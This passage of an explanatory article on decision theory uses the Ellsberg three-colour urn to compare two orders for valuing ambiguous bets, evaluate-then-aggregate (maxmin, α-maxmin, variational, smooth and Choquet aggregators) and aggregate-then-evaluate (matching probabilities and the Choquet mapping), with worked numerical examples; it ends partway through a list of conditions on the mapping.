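# Two orders for valuing ambiguous bets on the Ellsberg urn: evaluate then aggregate, or aggregate then evaluate

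## What makes a bet on the Ellsberg urn ambiguous, and what are the two ways to value it?

An Ellsberg urn holds coloured balls in proportions that the bettor only partly knows. Decision theorists use bets on such urns to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Risk* is uncertainty with known probabilities, as in a bet on a fair coin. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The urn is named after the economist Daniel Ellsberg, who used it in 1961 to argue that ambiguity changes what reasonable people choose.

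Valuing a bet with unknown odds involves dealing with the missing odds and weighing the prize against the chance of getting nothing. These two steps can come in either order. One way is to work out what the bet would be worth under every possible mix of balls, then combine those values into one. The other is to settle on a single set of odds, then value the bet at those odds. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Aggregate then evaluate*, named the first procedure *evaluate-then-aggregate* and the second *aggregate-then-evaluate*.

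### The urn and Ellsberg's pattern

The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. (Ellsberg's own urn had black balls instead of blue ones.) The number of blue balls, x, can be any whole number from 0 to 60, so the urn has 61 possible *compositions*. Someone then draws one ball at random. The chance of red is one third whatever x is. The chance of blue is x/90, which could be anywhere from 0 to two thirds, and the chance of yellow is (60 − x)/90.

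Now take four bets with the same $100 prize:

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Blue | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Blue or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People typically prefer the bet on red to the bet on blue, and also prefer blue-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, as Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, report. Each time they take the bet whose odds they know. No single assignment of probabilities to the three colours fits both choices:

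- Preferring red to blue implies P(red) > P(blue).
- Preferring blue-or-yellow to red-or-yellow implies P(blue) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and hence P(blue) > P(red).

This argument assumes only that people prefer a better chance at the same prize and that the probabilities of different colours can be added together. How much someone enjoys $100 or dislikes risk makes no difference, because all four bets have the same two payoffs. People who take the unknown odds both times run into the same contradiction, with the inequalities reversed.

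Putting probabilities on the compositions doesn't explain the usual pattern either. Suppose a bettor thinks all 61 are equally likely. The average number of blue balls is then 30, the overall chance of blue is one third, and the bettor should be indifferent within each pair. Unequal weights can change the overall chance of blue, but they still produce a single number, which cannot be both above and below one third as the usual pattern requires. A person who keeps that pattern must therefore do something other than average the chances across compositions and treat the result as ordinary odds.

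The conflict with standard theory comes from the yellow column. The bets on red and on blue both pay $0 if the ball is yellow. Raising that payment to $100 turns them into bets on red-or-yellow and blue-or-yellow. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 axioms underlie the standard theory of choice without given probabilities, held that such a change should never flip a preference, since the two options still pay the same on yellow. This *sure-thing principle* doesn't take into account that the change affects which bet has a known chance of winning. Adding yellow to blue turns an unknown chance into a known two thirds, while adding yellow to red turns a known third into an unknown chance.

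In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described this behaviour as "deliberate and orderly" and did not think it was simply a mistake. He suggested that people act conservatively, choosing as though bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, even though they don't expect the worst.

Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, replied in the same year with what Machina and Siniscalchi call the standard argument. If you prefer red to blue, and blue-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, then presumably you would rather toss a fair coin to choose between your two favourites than between the two bets you turned down. But exactly one bet in each pair pays, whichever colour is drawn. Both tosses therefore give an even chance of $100 whatever the urn contains, so you have no reason to prefer one to the other.

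The weak point in Raiffa's argument is the word "presumably". Blue and red-or-yellow are opposites, so every ball that makes one of them likelier to win makes the other less likely. A coin toss between them therefore cancels the ambiguity that made each unattractive alone, and someone who dislikes unknown odds can reject both bets separately and still be content with the toss. The argument does show that such a person must give up the rule that preferences between bets carry over to coin tosses between them.

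Machina and Siniscalchi review decades of experiments that found widespread aversion to ambiguity, mostly among students but also among business owners, actuaries and executives. In a 1979 experiment, MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the share of red balls in a 100-ball urn from 20% to 50%. With no red balls, everybody would choose blue and blue-or-yellow, and with only red balls, everybody would choose red and red-or-yellow. As the share of red rises, a person averse to ambiguity should switch from blue to red before switching from blue-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. MacCrimmon and Larsson found such a range between the two switches, where choosing red and blue-or-yellow conflicts with the sure-thing principle. The conflict was most frequent when 33% of the balls were red, which is almost exactly the proportion Ellsberg used.

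Ellsberg's other example offers a choice between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and an urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Crockett, Izhakian and Jamison, in *Ellsberg's Hidden Paradox*, compared this set-up with the single three-colour urn and found that attitudes to ambiguity, whether aversion or preference, were much weaker with the three-colour urn.

### Four acts and their distributions

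Equal prizes are ideal for exposing the contradiction, but they don't show how the amounts of money affect a decision. Van Oosten and Wang therefore use different prizes with the same urn.

A *state* is one way the uncertainty can turn out, as far as payment is concerned: here red, blue or yellow. An *act* is a rule that says what is paid in each state. A composition is neither of these. It fixes a probability for each state, but nobody in this example gets paid according to the composition itself, only according to the colour that comes out. (Van Oosten and Wang call compositions "models", the more general word, since most real uncertainty involves no urn.)

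Put an act together with a composition and the result is a *distribution*: a list of possible payments with a probability for each. To find it, add up the probabilities of all the states in which the act pays a given amount. These are the four acts:

| Act | Red | Blue | Yellow | Distribution with x blue balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | $4 | $0 | $0 | $4 with chance 1/3, otherwise $0 |
| B | $0 | $6 | $0 | $6 with chance x/90, otherwise $0 |
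| Y | $0 | $0 | $5 | $5 with chance (60 − x)/90, otherwise $0 |
| C | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 for certain |

R and C have known distributions, because x does not appear in their rows. R is risky but not ambiguous, and C is neither. B and Y are ambiguous because each has 61 possible distributions. So ambiguity is a property of an act, not of the urn. Replacing one yellow ball with a blue one raises B's chance of winning by 1/90 and lowers Y's by the same amount.

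### Turning a known distribution into a number

Some distributions are better than others for anyone who prefers more money to less. One distribution *first-order stochastically dominates* another if, for every amount, it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding that amount. Act B with 40 blue balls dominates act B with 20 blue balls because the prize is the same and the chance of winning it is twice as large. With 30 blue balls, B also dominates R because both win with chance one third, but B pays $6 and R pays $4.

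With 20 blue balls, neither bet dominates the other. R is more likely to pay more than $0, with a 1/3 chance against 2/9 for B, but only B can pay more than $5, also with a 2/9 chance. The choice therefore depends on how the bettor trades off the size of a prize against its likelihood.

A *statistic*, written γ, settles such trade-offs by giving a number to every known distribution. Van Oosten and Wang ask two things of it. A distribution that dominates another must get a number at least as high (and strictly higher unless the two are the same), and the number must not jump when a distribution changes only slightly. The simplest statistic is *expected value*, which multiplies each payment by its probability and adds the products. For R it gives

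4 × 1/3 + 0 × 2/3 = 1.33,

so by this standard R, at $1.33, is better than the sure dollar from C.

Many people would rather have the dollar. *Expected utility*, the standard statistic in economics, allows for this by first converting each payment into a utility and only then taking the average. Let the utility of a payment be its square root, so that each further dollar adds less than the one before. Then

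- R is worth √4 × 1/3 + √0 × 2/3 = 0.67
- C is worth √1 = 1

and the ranking reverses. The probabilities are the same as before. Only the attitude to risk has changed.

Utility units are hard to interpret, so economists often convert them back into money. The *certainty equivalent* of an act is the sure payment that the decision maker finds as good as the act. For R under square-root utility, it is the amount whose square root is 2/3, which is 4/9 of a dollar, or about 44 cents. For C, it is $1. The conversion never changes a ranking. Van Oosten and Wang prove that every ranking of distributions that some statistic can represent has exactly one representation in certainty equivalents.

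### Two orders for act B

This is not yet enough to value B, because a statistic works on one known distribution and B has 61 possible ones, one for each value of x from 0 to 60. B's expected value is 6 × x/90, or x/15 dollars, which ranges from $0 when the urn has no blue balls to $4 when it has 60. B is better than R if x is above 20 and worse if x is below 20, but the bettor doesn't know x.

The two procedures close this gap at different points:

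| | Evaluate-then-aggregate | Aggregate-then-evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The 61 possible distributions of B | Act B and what the bettor knows about the urn |
| First step | Apply γ under each composition, which gives 61 values U₀, U₁, …, U₆₀ | Choose one chance q of winning the $6 |
| Second step | Combine the 61 values with a rule ρ | Apply γ to "$6 with chance q, otherwise $0" |
| Result | ρ(U₀, U₁, …, U₆₀) | γ of that single distribution |
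| Where attitude to ambiguity enters | The second step | The first step |

In evaluate-then-aggregate, the rule ρ is the *aggregator*. If the statistic is expected value, the 61 values of B range from $0 to $4 in steps of about 7 cents, and B's overall value depends on how the bettor combines them. A very cautious bettor might keep only the lowest, as in the maxmin model, and value B at $0. A bettor who takes the plain average values it at $2. The smooth ambiguity model, also well known in this family, allows for attitudes in between.

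In aggregate-then-evaluate, the bettor builds caution into the odds instead of computing those 61 values. In Van Oosten and Wang's example, the bettor settles on a 0.25 chance of blue, which gives B an expected value of $6 × 0.25 = $1.50. This single distribution is the act's *representative distribution*, and the rule that assigns one to every act is the *act-to-distribution mapping*. B has only two possible payments, so one number is enough to describe its representative distribution; an act with three different payments would need two. The representative distribution reflects the bettor's information and caution together and need not match any real urn; a 0.25 chance of blue would require 22.5 blue balls. One way to build such distributions systematically is to replace probabilities with *capacities*, which need not add up across colours.

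Attitude to risk sits in the same place in both procedures, namely in γ.

The two procedures are older than their names, which date from December 2025. Van Oosten and Wang classify most established models of ambiguity as evaluate-then-aggregate, and note that Choquet expected utility, which David Schmeidler published in 1989, can be read as aggregate-then-evaluate. The economist Antoine Bommier proposed aggregate-then-evaluate as a general approach in 2014.

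The order makes no difference when there is no ambiguity. Act R has the same distribution under all 61 compositions, so with expected value as the statistic, evaluate-then-aggregate gives $1.33 for each composition, and any sensible aggregator returns $1.33. Aggregate-then-evaluate starts from the known chance of one third and also gives $1.33, provided that the bettor doesn't adjust known odds. The two procedures also agree on B once somebody counts the balls and finds, say, 24 blue ones. Only one composition is then possible, and both procedures value B at $6 × 24/90, or $1.60.

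## How does one value an act by evaluating it under every composition first?

Evaluate-then-aggregate first works out what each act would be worth for every possible number x of blue balls. For a risk-neutral bettor, whose statistic γ is expected value, B is worth x/15 dollars and Y is worth (60 − x)/18 dollars, so Y's value falls from $3.33 to $0 as B's rises. R is worth $1.33 and C is worth $1 whatever x is. The aggregator ρ then turns each act's list of values into a single value.

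### The formal definition

Write Uₓ(X) for the number that γ gives to the distribution of act X under composition x, and read ≿ as "is at least as good as". A preference is evaluate-then-aggregate if some γ and some ρ satisfy

X ≿ Y if and only if ρ(U₀(X), …, U₆₀(X)) ≥ ρ(U₀(Y), …, U₆₀(Y)).

Van Oosten and Wang use the certainty-equivalent form of γ, so every entry in the list is an amount of money. The list then looks like a second kind of bet, one that pays $0.07 if the urn holds one blue ball, $0.13 if it holds two, and so on. They impose three conditions on preferences over such lists:

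- A list with entries at least as high everywhere is at least as good.
- Preferences do not jump. For any list, the sure amounts at least as good as it form a closed set, and so do the sure amounts no better than it.
- Among lists that repeat a single number, a higher number is strictly better.

These conditions guarantee that a numerical ρ exists. The first also commits the bettor to model-wise dominance, the principle that an act at least as good under every composition is at least as good overall. This implies a weaker principle that is hard to object to, that X is at least as good as Y if it pays at least as much whatever colour is drawn. In that case X's distribution dominates Y's under every composition, so γ never ranks X below Y, and ρ preserves that ranking.

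The conditions allow many different aggregators. One could return the entry for x = 30 and ignore the other 60, which would value B at $2, as in an ordinary bet with known odds. The models below differ in how they use the rest of the list. Most of them apply expected utility when the odds are known, so the formulas use Eₓ[u(X)], the expected utility of act X under composition x. For the risk-neutral bettor, this is the dollar value in the list.

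### Searching for the worst composition

The maxmin model values an act by its lowest entry:

V(X) = min Eₓ[u(X)], over all x in a set Q of compositions.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986 working paper, published in 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a simple reason for valuing a bet by its worst case. A person facing an unknown urn has too little information to settle on one prior (one assignment of probabilities), so they consider a set of priors possible. Because they are averse to uncertainty, they judge each bet by its minimum expected utility over that set.

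If Q contains all 61 compositions, the worst case for B is an urn without blue balls and the worst case for Y is an urn without yellow ones. Both acts are worth $0, and the risk-neutral ranking is R ≻ C ≻ B ~ Y. The two worst cases can't both be true of the same urn, but they don't need to be, because the model takes the minimum separately for each act.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on choices, chiefly certainty independence and uncertainty aversion. *Certainty independence* requires that a preference between two acts survive when a coin toss replaces each of them, with the same probability, by the same sure outcome. In standard theory, the preference must also survive replacement by any third act, and Raiffa's coin toss relied on that stronger condition. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that a coin toss between two equally good acts be at least as good as either.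 For example, maxmin values a $5 bet on blue and a $5 bet on yellow at $0 each, but a fair toss between them wins with probability one third whatever the urn holds, so it is worth $1.67. A person's choices satisfy these two conditions, together with ordering, continuity and monotonicity, exactly when maxmin over some set of priors represents those choices.

They also connected their result to the minimax rule that the statistician Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for cases where a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter doesn't know it.

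The set Q need not contain every composition the urn allows. A bettor who considers only compositions with 20 to 40 blue balls values B at $1.33 and Y at $1.11, and so ranks both above the sure dollar.

The α-maxmin model also takes the best composition into account:

V(X) = α min Eₓ[u(X)] + (1 − α) max Eₓ[u(X)], with α between 0 and 1.

Over all 61 compositions, B is worth 4(1 − α) dollars and Y is worth 3.33(1 − α) dollars. At α = 0.5, both are worth more than R. B is worth less than R once α exceeds 2/3, and less than the sure dollar once α exceeds 3/4.

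In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (2002, journal version 2004), Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci derived this model as a special case. They pointed to experiments in which people sometimes seek ambiguity, and wanted to separate how much ambiguity a person perceives from how the person reacts to it. So they kept all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions except uncertainty aversion. The resulting formula looks like α-maxmin, except that the weight on the worst case can vary from act to act. A constant weight gives α-maxmin, and a constant weight of 1 gives maxmin.

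Both models treat membership of Q as all or nothing. An urn with no blue balls at all counts for as much as one with 29, provided that both are in the set. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replaced the set with a penalty c(x) that makes some compositions less influential:

V(X) = min {Eₓ[u(X)] + c(x)}, over all x.

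The minimum is now taken over the sum of the act's value under each composition and the penalty for that composition. Suppose the penalty in dollars is 1.25 × ((x − 30)/30)². It is zero for an even mix of blue and yellow and rises to $1.25 when either color is absent. For B the minimum is at x = 6, where the act is worth $0.40 and the penalty is $0.80, so B is worth $1.20. For Y it is at x = 50, where the act's value and the penalty are each about $0.56, so Y is worth $1.11. The ranking becomes R ≻ B ≻ Y ≻ C.

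A penalty that is zero inside a set and infinite outside it gives maxmin as a special case. Another special case is Hansen and Sargent's multiplier model, in which the penalty grows with relative entropy, a measure of how far a distribution is from a reference distribution. Macroeconomists were already using that model to guard against errors in their assumptions, and Maccheroni and colleagues presented their result as a rigorous foundation for it.

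### Weighing all the compositions

The minimum in these models usually depends on one or two entries in the list. The smooth ambiguity model uses all of them. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, gave each composition a subjective probability μ(x) and applied a second utility function, φ, before averaging:

V(X) = Σ μ(x) φ(Eₓ[u(X)]).

Let the risk-neutral bettor think all 61 compositions equally likely, and let φ be the square root. Then

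- the average of √(x/15) over x = 0, …, 60 is 1.327, and squaring it to return to dollars gives $1.76 for B
- the average of √((60 − x)/18) is 1.211, which gives $1.47 for Y.

Under a plain average, B would be worth $2 and Y $1.67. Because of the ambiguity, the bettor values B 24 cents lower and Y 20 cents lower, and ranks the acts B ≻ Y ≻ R ≻ C. The ambiguous acts rank highest here only because they have larger prizes. With $100 on every bet, the same person values red at $33.33 and blue at $29.35, and values blue-or-yellow at $66.67 and red-or-yellow at $65.16, which is Ellsberg's pattern.

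The curvature of φ determines how much ambiguity lowers a bet's value. With φ(z) = −e^(−θz)/θ, the form Klibanoff and colleagues derived for constant ambiguity aversion, B is worth $1.39 at θ = 1, $1.02 at θ = 2 and $0.34 at θ = 10. As θ grows without bound, the value approaches the maxmin value over the same compositions.

In the working-paper version, Klibanoff and colleagues built the model from three assumptions. First, choices between bets with known odds follow expected utility with a function u. Second, choices between *second-order acts*, which are bets on the composition itself (say, $10 if the urn holds fewer than 20 blue balls), follow expected utility with beliefs μ and a possibly different function v. Third, an ordinary act is as good as the second-order act that pays the ordinary act's certainty equivalent under each composition. This third assumption is the evaluate-then-aggregate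 order. The function φ is v applied to the inverse of u, so it is concave when the bettor is more cautious about which composition is right than about draws with known odds.

A bettor's attitude to ambiguity also depends on their caution about known odds. If the bettor has square-root utility for known odds and a linear v, B's certainty equivalent with x blue balls is 6 × (x/90)² dollars, and the plain average of these over all compositions is $0.90. The same bettor would pay only $0.67 for B if the chance of blue were known to be one third. φ is now the square function, which is convex, so the bettor is ambiguity seeking even though a plain average looks neutral.

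The motivation is that a guess about a composition is less reliable information than a stated probability. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed. That person may act more cautiously on this guess than on a lottery with a known 20% chance. Klibanoff and colleagues also wanted a model in which an economist can change a person's attitude to ambiguity without changing the person's information.

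Giraud (2014), in *Second order beliefs models of choice under imprecise risk*, puts the departure from standard theory in the weights instead of in a second utility function. His formula, which Amarante had studied in 2009, is

V(X) = ∫ Eₓ[u(X)] dν(x),

where ν is a capacity, a set function that gives larger sets at least as much weight as the sets they contain but need not add up. The integral is a *Choquet integral*. To compute it for B, go up the list of values in steps of 1/15 of a dollar. The k-th step pays off only if the urn has at least k blue balls, so weight that step by ν of the set of such compositions, and add up all 60 steps.

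For example, let a set of n compositions have weight (n/61)². "At least 31 blue" contains 30 compositions and weighs 0.24, while "at most 30 blue" contains 31 and weighs 0.26. Together they make only 0.50, and the missing half is the room for caution. B is then worth

1/15 × [(60/61)² + (59/61)² + … + (1/61)²] = $1.32,

one cent less than R, and Y is worth $1.10. Although the capacity is not additive, this is still evaluate-then-aggregate, because ν weighs sets of compositions and not sets of colours.

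Giraud's case against the smooth model is partly empirical. He cites a 2011 portfolio experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which ordinary expected utility fitted about 60% of subjects well, and the rest showed a kind of ambiguity aversion that the smooth specification could not explain. He adds that one experiment is not enough to discard the model. He also argues that for any φ, some rescaling of the payoffs creates a new Ellsberg-type choice that the model cannot accommodate. A drawback of the Choquet version is that the capacity ν is hard to interpret. Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022) note in *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences* that a person can satisfy uncertainty aversion without ν being convex, so one cannot simply infer the attitude from the capacity.

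For the risk-neutral bettor, R is worth $1.33 and C is worth $1 under every one of these aggregators:

| Aggregator | B | Y | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin over all 61 compositions | $0 | $0 | R ≻ C ≻ B ~ Y |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.8 | $0.80 | $0.67 | R ≻ C ≻ B ≻ Y |
| Variational, quadratic penalty | $1.20 | $1.11 | R ≻ B ≻ Y ≻ C |
| Choquet, squared weights | $1.32 | $1.10 | R ≻ B ≻ Y ≻ C |
| Smooth, equal weights, square root | $1.76 | $1.47 | B ≻ Y ≻ R ≻ C |

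B has a higher value than Y in every row except the first. B's values are Y's values in reverse order, multiplied by 1.2, and all five examples are symmetric in blue and yellow.

### Statistics other than expected utility

The definition doesn't require γ to be expected utility, and the *Allais paradox* is a well-known reason to want something else. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility rules out this combination because the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) exceeds 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse.

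*Rank-dependent utility* allows both choices. It applies a weighting function ψ to the chance of getting at least a given amount. Suppose ψ(p) = p², u($1 million) = 1 and u($5 million) = 1.4. Then the sure million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.99² + 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.984. In the second pair, the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.0140 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.0121.

Most models of ambiguity reduce to expected utility when the odds are known, and so they inherit the Allais problem. Laeven and Stadje (2026), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, call this undesirable in a descriptive theory. Theirs puts rank-dependent utility inside a variational aggregator:

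V(X) = min {E_Q[rank-dependent utility of X] + c(Q)}.

For the urn, the state settled first is the composition, and the draw then has known odds. Q assigns a weight to each composition, and the minimum is taken over all such weightings.

With ψ(p) = p² and utility linear in money, R is worth 4 × (1/3)² = $0.44, and B with x blue balls is worth 6 × (x/90)². (Square-root expected utility gives the same certainty equivalents for bets with one prize, but an equal chance of $1 or $4 is worth $2.25 under it and $1.75 under this rank-dependent statistic.) If no weighting of the compositions carries a penalty, the worst one puts all the weight on the worst composition, and the ranking is C ≻ R ≻ B ~ Y. If only equal weights are allowed, B is worth $0.90 and Y $0.75, so the ranking becomes C ≻ B ≻ Y ≻ R, with R last despite its known odds.

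That last ranking reflects a more general problem. With the same γ and equal weights, $4 on blue is worth $0.60 and $4 on red only $0.44. The bettor is pessimistic about known odds but still prefers the unknown ones, which is the opposite of Ellsberg's pattern. This happens because squaring makes a favourable composition raise the value by more than an unfavourable one lowers it.

In a related model from *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, Dean and Ortoleva's decision maker evaluates each lottery with the worst of a set of convex probability distortions, then takes the expectation over states with the worst of a set of priors. If the states are the urn's compositions, this is also evaluate-then-aggregate, with caution in both steps. Dean and Ortoleva derive the model from a single preference for hedging that covers both risk and ambiguity, partly because subjects in their earlier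 experiment who showed either the Allais or the Ellsberg paradox were significantly more likely to show the other. But caution in both steps doesn't guarantee Ellsberg's pattern. The pattern can reverse if people distort known odds more than unknown ones, and Dean and Ortoleva need an additional axiom to exclude this. Uzi Segal had linked the two paradoxes in the 1980s by treating ambiguous acts as two-stage lotteries.

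### What the ingredients are supposed to represent

Economists usually take the set of compositions, or the weights on them, to represent beliefs, γ to represent attitude to risk, and the rest of ρ to represent attitude to ambiguity. In the smooth model, these three parts are μ, u and φ. In α-maxmin, they are a set Q, a utility u and a weight α. The variational model uses u for risk and c for ambiguity.

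Maxmin fits this scheme badly. If one bettor considers all 61 compositions and another considers only 20 to 40, the second may know more about how the urn was filled, or may know the same and be less cautious. Klibanoff and colleagues object that the set of compositions mixes belief with attitude, so an economist who enlarges it cannot tell which has changed. Giraud makes the related point that maxmin, despite its reputation for extreme pessimism, is very pessimistic only if the set contains every composition consistent with the person's information.

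Ghirardato and colleagues separate the ambiguity a bettor perceives from the bettor's reaction to it. X is *unambiguously preferred* to Y if the bettor prefers X to Y and still does when any third act is mixed equally into both. This relation determines a set of priors, and X has at least as much expected utility as Y under every prior in the set. They take the set as the perceived ambiguity and the weight on its worst member as the reaction. On this reading, maxmin expresses the greatest possible aversion to whatever ambiguity the bettor perceives.

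For a constant α, however, the separation breaks down on the urn. The expected utility of any act on three colours is linear in x, so an α-maxmin bettor with α = 0.8 and all 61 compositions gives every act the same value as a maxmin bettor who considers only 12 to 48 blue balls. Both value B at $0.80 and Y at $0.67, for example. Choices among acts on this urn therefore cannot be used to distinguish a moderate reaction to a lot of ambiguity from an extreme reaction to less of it.

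The difficulty extends beyond this example. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011), in *The [alpha]-MEU model*, proved that, with finitely many states, an α-maxmin preference satisfies the axioms of Ghirardato and colleagues only if α is 0 or 1. Hartmann (2021), who gave the model a different axiomatic basis, describes its "multiplicity of representation" as well known. Chandrasekher and colleagues also show that a single α cannot represent people who avoid ambiguity from unfamiliar sources, such as foreign stocks, but seek it from familiar ones.

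Treating γ as the whole of risk attitude also causes a problem. Ghirardato and colleagues attribute every departure from expected utility to ambiguity, and acknowledge that this overstates perceived ambiguity in anyone who shows the Allais pattern with known odds. Nehring (2016) is sceptical of such readings in general, arguing that a representation theorem redescribes behaviour compactly and that formal inference alone cannot establish from behaviour what is in someone's mind.

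The smooth model's labels are better justified, because bets on the composition could reveal μ and v separately. Such bets are feasible for an urn, which somebody can open, but much harder to arrange for most real uncertainty. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, therefore derive the smooth formula from preferences over ordinary acts alone. They study the case where the decision maker believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities, as repeated draws with replacement would reveal x.

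The meaning of μ is still in dispute. Giraud discusses an example by Larry Epstein in which a draw from a second urn decides the composition of the first. An ambiguity-averse bettor prefers red to blue, then learns that her beliefs about the second urn were exactly right, so the overall chance of blue is a known one third. Epstein argues that the news gives her no reason to change her beliefs or her tastes, so the smooth model implies that she still prefers red, even though there is no longer any ambiguity to justify it. Klibanoff and colleagues replied in 2012 that knowing a probability differs from believing it, and that once she knows it she can treat blue as an ordinary one-third chance. Giraud partly sides with them, because Epstein's contradiction depends on the extra assumption that objective information leaves beliefs unchanged. The formula doesn't distinguish between a μ that is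 a guess and one that is a fact. Giraud's own model does, by making the available information part of what the person ranks.

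## How does one value an act by reducing it to a single distribution first?

In aggregate-then-evaluate, the bettor settles on one chance of winning for each ambiguous bet. Van Oosten and Wang use 0.25 for B and 0.28 for Y. R and C keep the distributions they already have, so the bettor only has to apply a statistic:

| Act | Representative distribution | Expected value | Expected square-root utility |
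|---|---|---|---|
| B | $6 with chance 0.25, otherwise $0 | $1.50 | 0.61 |
| Y | $5 with chance 0.28, otherwise $0 | $1.40 | 0.63 |
| R | $4 with chance 1/3, otherwise $0 | $1.33 | 0.67 |
| C | $1 for certain | $1.00 | 1.00 |

Using the same chances, a risk-neutral bettor ranks B ≻ Y ≻ R ≻ C, and a bettor with square-root utility ranks the bets in reverse, C ≻ R ≻ Y ≻ B. B and Y switch places because taking square roots reduces B's advantage in prize from 20% to about 10%, which is less than Y's 12% advantage in chance.

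No urn composition gives both a 0.25 chance of blue and a 0.28 chance of yellow. Those chances would require 22.5 blue balls and 25.2 yellow ones, or 47.7 in all, but every possible urn has 60 balls that are not red. The two chances sum to 0.53, which is less than the known 2/3 chance of blue or yellow. Van Oosten and Wang associate a sum below 2/3 with aversion to ambiguity and a sum above 2/3 with a taste for it. Each number is the chance the bettor is willing to act on when a prize depends on that colour, so the shortfall isn't an arithmetic error.

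For the general definition, write D(X) for the representative distribution of act X. A preference is aggregate-then-evaluate if some mapping D and some statistic γ satisfy

X ≿ Y if and only if γ(D(X)) ≥ γ(D(Y)).

The simplest mapping assigns every act its distribution under one fixed composition, say 30 blue balls. This is ordinary choice with a single set of probabilities, and any reaction to ambiguity appears as a departure from it. The definition alone would let D assign a worse distribution to an act that pays more on every colour, so a usable model needs a systematic way to construct D.

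### Finding the chance that matches blue

An experimenter can infer the number 0.25 from the bettor's choices. The experimenter offers a choice between $6 if the ball is blue and $6 if a spinner lands on green, and varies how much of the dial is green. The spinner is at least as good as the urn when the dial is all green, and no better when none of it is. The *matching probability* of blue is the green share in between at which the bettor doesn't care which bet they get.

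Both bettors in the table above would answer 0.25, despite their different attitudes to risk. Each bet pays either $6 or nothing, so the choice depends only on which chance of winning seems higher.

The urn could not replace the spinner, because its only known chances, apart from 0 and 1, are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for blue or yellow. Van Oosten and Wang therefore assume a separate source of unambiguous events that supplies every probability between 0 and 1.

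The matching probabilities of all the events together form a capacity ν, this time over sets of colours. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and the values in between need not add up as ordinary probabilities do. The urn has six events that are neither impossible nor certain:

| Event | ν |
|---|---|
| Blue | 0.25 |
| Yellow | 0.28 |
| Red | 0.33 |
| Red or blue | 0.58 |
| Red or yellow | 0.61 |
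| Blue or yellow | 0.67 |

The values for "red" and "blue or yellow" are their known odds. A capacity that respects all known odds is *risk conforming*. Van Oosten and Wang's example omits values for "red or blue" and "red or yellow", so the table adds red's known third to the other colour's value. With equal prizes, this capacity gives Ellsberg's pattern, with "red" valued above "blue" (0.33 to 0.25) and "blue or yellow" above "red or yellow" (0.67 to 0.61).

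### The Choquet mapping

Act B pays either $6 or nothing, so valuing it takes only one value of ν. Suppose act T pays $9 on blue, $4 on red and $1 on yellow. The values of ν for the three colours are 0.25, 0.33 and 0.28, which add up to only 0.86, so using them as probabilities to weight the payments leads to absurd choices. For example, an act that pays $1.02 on blue, $1.01 on red and $1.00 on yellow would be worth 87 cents, less than a sure dollar, although it never pays less than a dollar.

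The *Choquet mapping* avoids this by applying ν to the event that the act pays more than a given amount:

chance that D(X) exceeds t = ν(X > t), for every amount t.

For T, this gives:

| Amount t | Colours on which T pays more than t | ν |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1 | All three | 1 |
| From $1 to just under $4 | Red, blue | 0.58 |
| From $4 to just under $9 | Blue | 0.25 |
| $9 or more | None | 0 |

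The differences between successive rows are the chances of each payment: 0.42 for $1, 0.33 for $4 and 0.25 for $9. These chances add up to 1 for any act and any capacity, because the column always starts at 1 and ends at 0.

Yellow has a chance of 0.42 here, although its matching probability is 0.28. If blue and yellow swap payments, so that yellow pays $9 and blue pays $1, the chances become 0.28 for yellow, 0.33 for red and 0.39 for blue. The mapping is cautious because it adds the 0.14 missing from the simple sum to the chance of the worst payment, so a colour gets a lower chance when it brings the best payment than when it brings the worst.

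T's expected value is now 9 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.33 + 1 × 0.42 = $4.00. With square-root utility, its expected utility is 3 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.33 + 1 × 0.42 = 1.83, so its certainty equivalent is $3.36.

The last calculation is an instance of Schmeidler's *Choquet expected utility*. In his model, an act is worth the Choquet integral of its utility, ∫u(X)dν. For T, this is the utility that the bettor gets in any case, √1 = 1, plus each further step in utility, weighted by ν of the event that the act reaches it:

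1 + (2 − 1) × ν(red or blue) + (3 − 2) × ν(blue) = 1 + 0.58 + 0.25 = 1.83.

The two calculations contain the same terms in a different order, so they agree for every act. Choquet expected utility is therefore the Choquet mapping followed by expected utility. Unlike in Giraud's model, the compositions don't appear in the formula.

### Why this mapping and not another?

Van Oosten and Wang consider three conditions on the mapping D:

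- **R1.** If X pays at least as much as Y on every colour, then D(X) first-order stochastically dominates D(Y).
- **R2.** If the payments of a bounded sequence of acts approach those of X in every state, then their representative distributions approach D(X).
- **R3.** Converting payments into utility before applying D gives the same distribution as converting them afterwards.

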